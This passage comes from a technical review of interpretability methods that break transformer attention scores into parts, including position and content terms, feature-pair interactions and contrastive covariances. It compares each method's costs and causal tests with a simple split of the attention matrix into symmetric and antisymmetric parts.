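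They plotted the terms for several attention patterns associated with induction heads. The position-position term accounted for attention to neighbouring tokens, and the content-content term accounted for attention to identical tokens and to the tokens that followed earlier copies. They conclude that induction heads match token information and don't memorise relative positions. "Content" here includes some information about order, such as the record that "Ada" came just before "Lovelace", because that information varies from text to text.

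These four terms stay the same under some changes that alter the split. If u · x = 1 for every token vector x, then u is at right angles to every difference from the mean, including every p and c. Adding c_0 u^T to W, for any vector c_0, therefore doesn't change any of the four terms. Neither does stretching the token vectors and adjusting W to compensate.

The method needs texts (Song and Zhong used about 6,400 for their main measurements) but no training. Its main weakness is that it covers only positions stored in the token vectors. On web text, the relative size of the positional part was 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.78 in BERT, but 0.30 in BLOOM, which brings in position through a distance penalty, and 0.14 in Llama 2, which uses rotation. The evidence is also a set of plots, since Song and Zhong didn't remove a term and check what happened to the head.

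In *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) combine this method with the SVD. They measure how much of each mode comes from position and how much from content, using 5,000 images and two vision transformers. Simple classifiers trained to recover a patch's location did no better than chance on the content part, so the separation had worked. Content-content interactions were the largest, followed by content-position ones. Some position-position modes connected left and right or top and bottom, the kind of spatial direction that N might represent in an image model.

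The split could also be combined with this method. Splitting only the position-position term would compare, for example, the score that position 5 gives position 4 with the score that position 4 gives position 5, regardless of which words are there. In BERT, which uses both scores, that would measure a preference for earlier or later tokens much better than the size of N does.

### Sums over pairs of features

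Kamath and colleagues break scores down further, using features from sparse autoencoders. They write a token vector as a sum of feature directions d_a, each multiplied by its strength f_a, plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out the score gives one term for each pair of features:

f_a(i) f_b(j) d_a^T W d_b

The number d_a^T W d_b is the strength of the link from feature a to feature b, and swapping a and b gives the strength of the reverse link. Comparing the two shows, for example, whether adjectives attend to nouns, nouns to adjectives, or both.

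Kamath and colleagues' clearest example is a prompt that asks Claude 3.5 Haiku a yes-or-no question: whether the colour of a banana is yellow. The model answers "Yes", or "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". They found two sets of heads that attend from the colour to "banana". In "concordance heads", the yellow-banana interaction raises the score and the red-banana interaction lowers it. In "discordance heads", the signs are reversed.

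They then strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads only. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This is a strong test because the explanation predicted which heads would change, in which direction, and what the model would answer. The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

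The weights showed some sign of this difference, since the eigenvalues of W tended to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. The eigenvalues sum to the trace of W, which equals the trace of S, so someone who had split the matrices could have noticed the difference in S, but not in the symmetry score.

Kamath and colleagues describe several limits of their method. It explains scores, but attention also depends on the competing scores of other tokens, and finding the important negative effects still takes manual inspection. Rotary positions add information that isn't in the token vectors. Error terms can hide part of the computation, as they did when the researchers tried to trace how the model recognises a correct answer to a multiple-choice question. In an induction example, they had to steer 3% to 10% of the model's heads, apparently because later heads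 compensated for the ones they changed. When they froze the other heads' attention, they needed to steer fewer than half as many.

The pieces also depend on the autoencoder, because a different one might find different features. If the features share part of a direction common to all tokens, a change to W that has no effect on attention can still change individual terms. This isn't a problem if the autoencoder's bias contains the whole shared direction.

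The method has since become easier to use outside Anthropic. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers a related version by a team at Fudan University for the open model Qwen3-1.7B. HeadVis, a later tool in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, shows feature interactions alongside low-rank components of a head. A head's behaviour on a broad range of text can look quite different from its behaviour on one dataset, according to the HeadVis documentation, so concordance heads may do more than check facts.

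### Contrastive covariances

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, need no autoencoder, but they have to choose a feature in advance. For each query q, they take one key k⁺ that matches it on the chosen feature and one key k⁻ that doesn't, keeping other features the same. They then compute

ΔC = average of q (k⁺)^T - average of q (k⁻)^T

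Taking the difference ΔC cancels whatever the two cases share, and an SVD of ΔC gives the directions in which queries and keys match on the feature. Counting the singular values needed to reach 99% of ΔC's squared size gives an estimate of the number of directions.

They first tried this on a toy task with a known answer. A head receives 16 items, each with a label and two hidden codes, and a selector with the same codes as one of the items. The head has to attend to the matching item and output its label. The method recovered the number of dimensions in each code as long as the head's keys had enough dimensions for both codes. Otherwise the head compressed the codes into shared dimensions and the estimates were wrong. When they swapped both codes between the keys of two items, all the attention moved from one item to the other. Swapping random directions moved much less of it.

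The split would handle this head badly. The task stores the codes in different random directions in the selector and the items, so matching them requires a set of nearly one-way links. The head also uses scores in only one direction, from the selector to the items, as a head with a causal mask would.

Lee and colleagues then studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B that attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. Each of five categories needed only one direction. Swapping the keys' components in these five directions moved far more attention to an item from another category than swapping five random directions did, but it didn't move all of it.

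They also looked at heads that answer questions such as which box the jam is in, after a list of nine objects and their boxes. These heads matched both the object's place in the list, which needed two or three directions, and its identity, which needed nine or ten. Swapping either moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Matching by place complicates the idea that similarity and order belong to different parts of W, because the heads use order by matching it. For example, a query for the second object attends to the second box.

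Lee and colleagues don't report what percentage of the score the two matches explain overall. They show the breakdown for one example as a bar chart, with a visible unexplained remainder for each token. How much the remainder varies between tokens matters more than its size, since the softmax would cancel a remainder that was the same for all of them.

Adding a fixed vector to every key leaves ΔC unchanged, because the vector cancels in the subtraction. Changing the basis that queries and keys share preserves the exact rank of ΔC but can change its singular values, as well as the 99% estimate and the result of a swap. In rotary models, the rotation limits the choice of basis.

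### Costs and guarantees

The table compares the methods with the split.

| Method | What it needs | Do its pieces stay the same when attention does? | Main causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric-skew split | Weights | No | Removing or rescaling a part, mostly without controls of equal size |
| SVD of W | Weights, plus texts to rank the modes | No, unless applied to row-centred scores | Deleting low-ranked modes did little harm in some layers |
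| Position and content | Thousands of texts | Yes, for the changes considered here | None |
| Feature pairs | Texts and trained autoencoders | Only if the bias contains the shared direction | Changing a colour feature reversed the model's answer |
| Contrastive covariances | A chosen feature and matched examples | The exact rank does, but the directions can change | Swapping components moved attention as predicted |

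The split is still the easiest to compute. One can get the symmetry score from W_Q and W_K without ever forming W, because

Tr(W²) = Tr((W_K^T W_Q)²) and ‖W‖² = Tr(W_K^T W_K W_Q^T W_Q)

Scoring a GPT-2 small head with the split takes about 9 million multiplications, so a laptop can score all 144 heads in under a second. The method doesn't require choosing texts, features or a number of modes. The symmetric and antisymmetric parts add up to W exactly, and the expected score of a random head is known. This makes the split useful for tracking thousands of heads through training, or for picking out unusual heads to study with a slower method.

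The SVD shares most of these advantages, and the average cosine is also one number per head. But the split is always unique, while the SVD isn't when two modes have the same size. The symmetric part, S, also gives an exact condition for two tokens to attend more to each other than to themselves, as "cat" and "dog" do in GPT-2's L1H5.

No study from 2026 seems to have compared how well the split and one of these methods explain the same heads. Tiwari and colleagues edited the same heads both ways, but they did it to reduce invented objects rather than to find out what the heads do. Jamil and Kapadia applied the SVD to each part after splitting the scores, so they didn't test the SVD as an alternative to the split.

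O'Desky comes closest, by computing both kinds of measurement for each head. He describes each head with four numbers based on the size of N and the eigenvalues of S. In 13 of the 14 models, these numbers cluster near the values that a single link u v^T can have, even though the heads have high participation ratios, which means they contain many links. The split's summary numbers can therefore be similar for a head with one link and a head with dozens.

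Llama's category heads would be good candidates for a proper comparison. Their weights are public, and researchers have already used contrastive covariances to find directions that shift the heads' attention. One could trace those directions back to the token vectors, calculate how each category's link divides between S and N, and check whether removing either part has the predicted effect.
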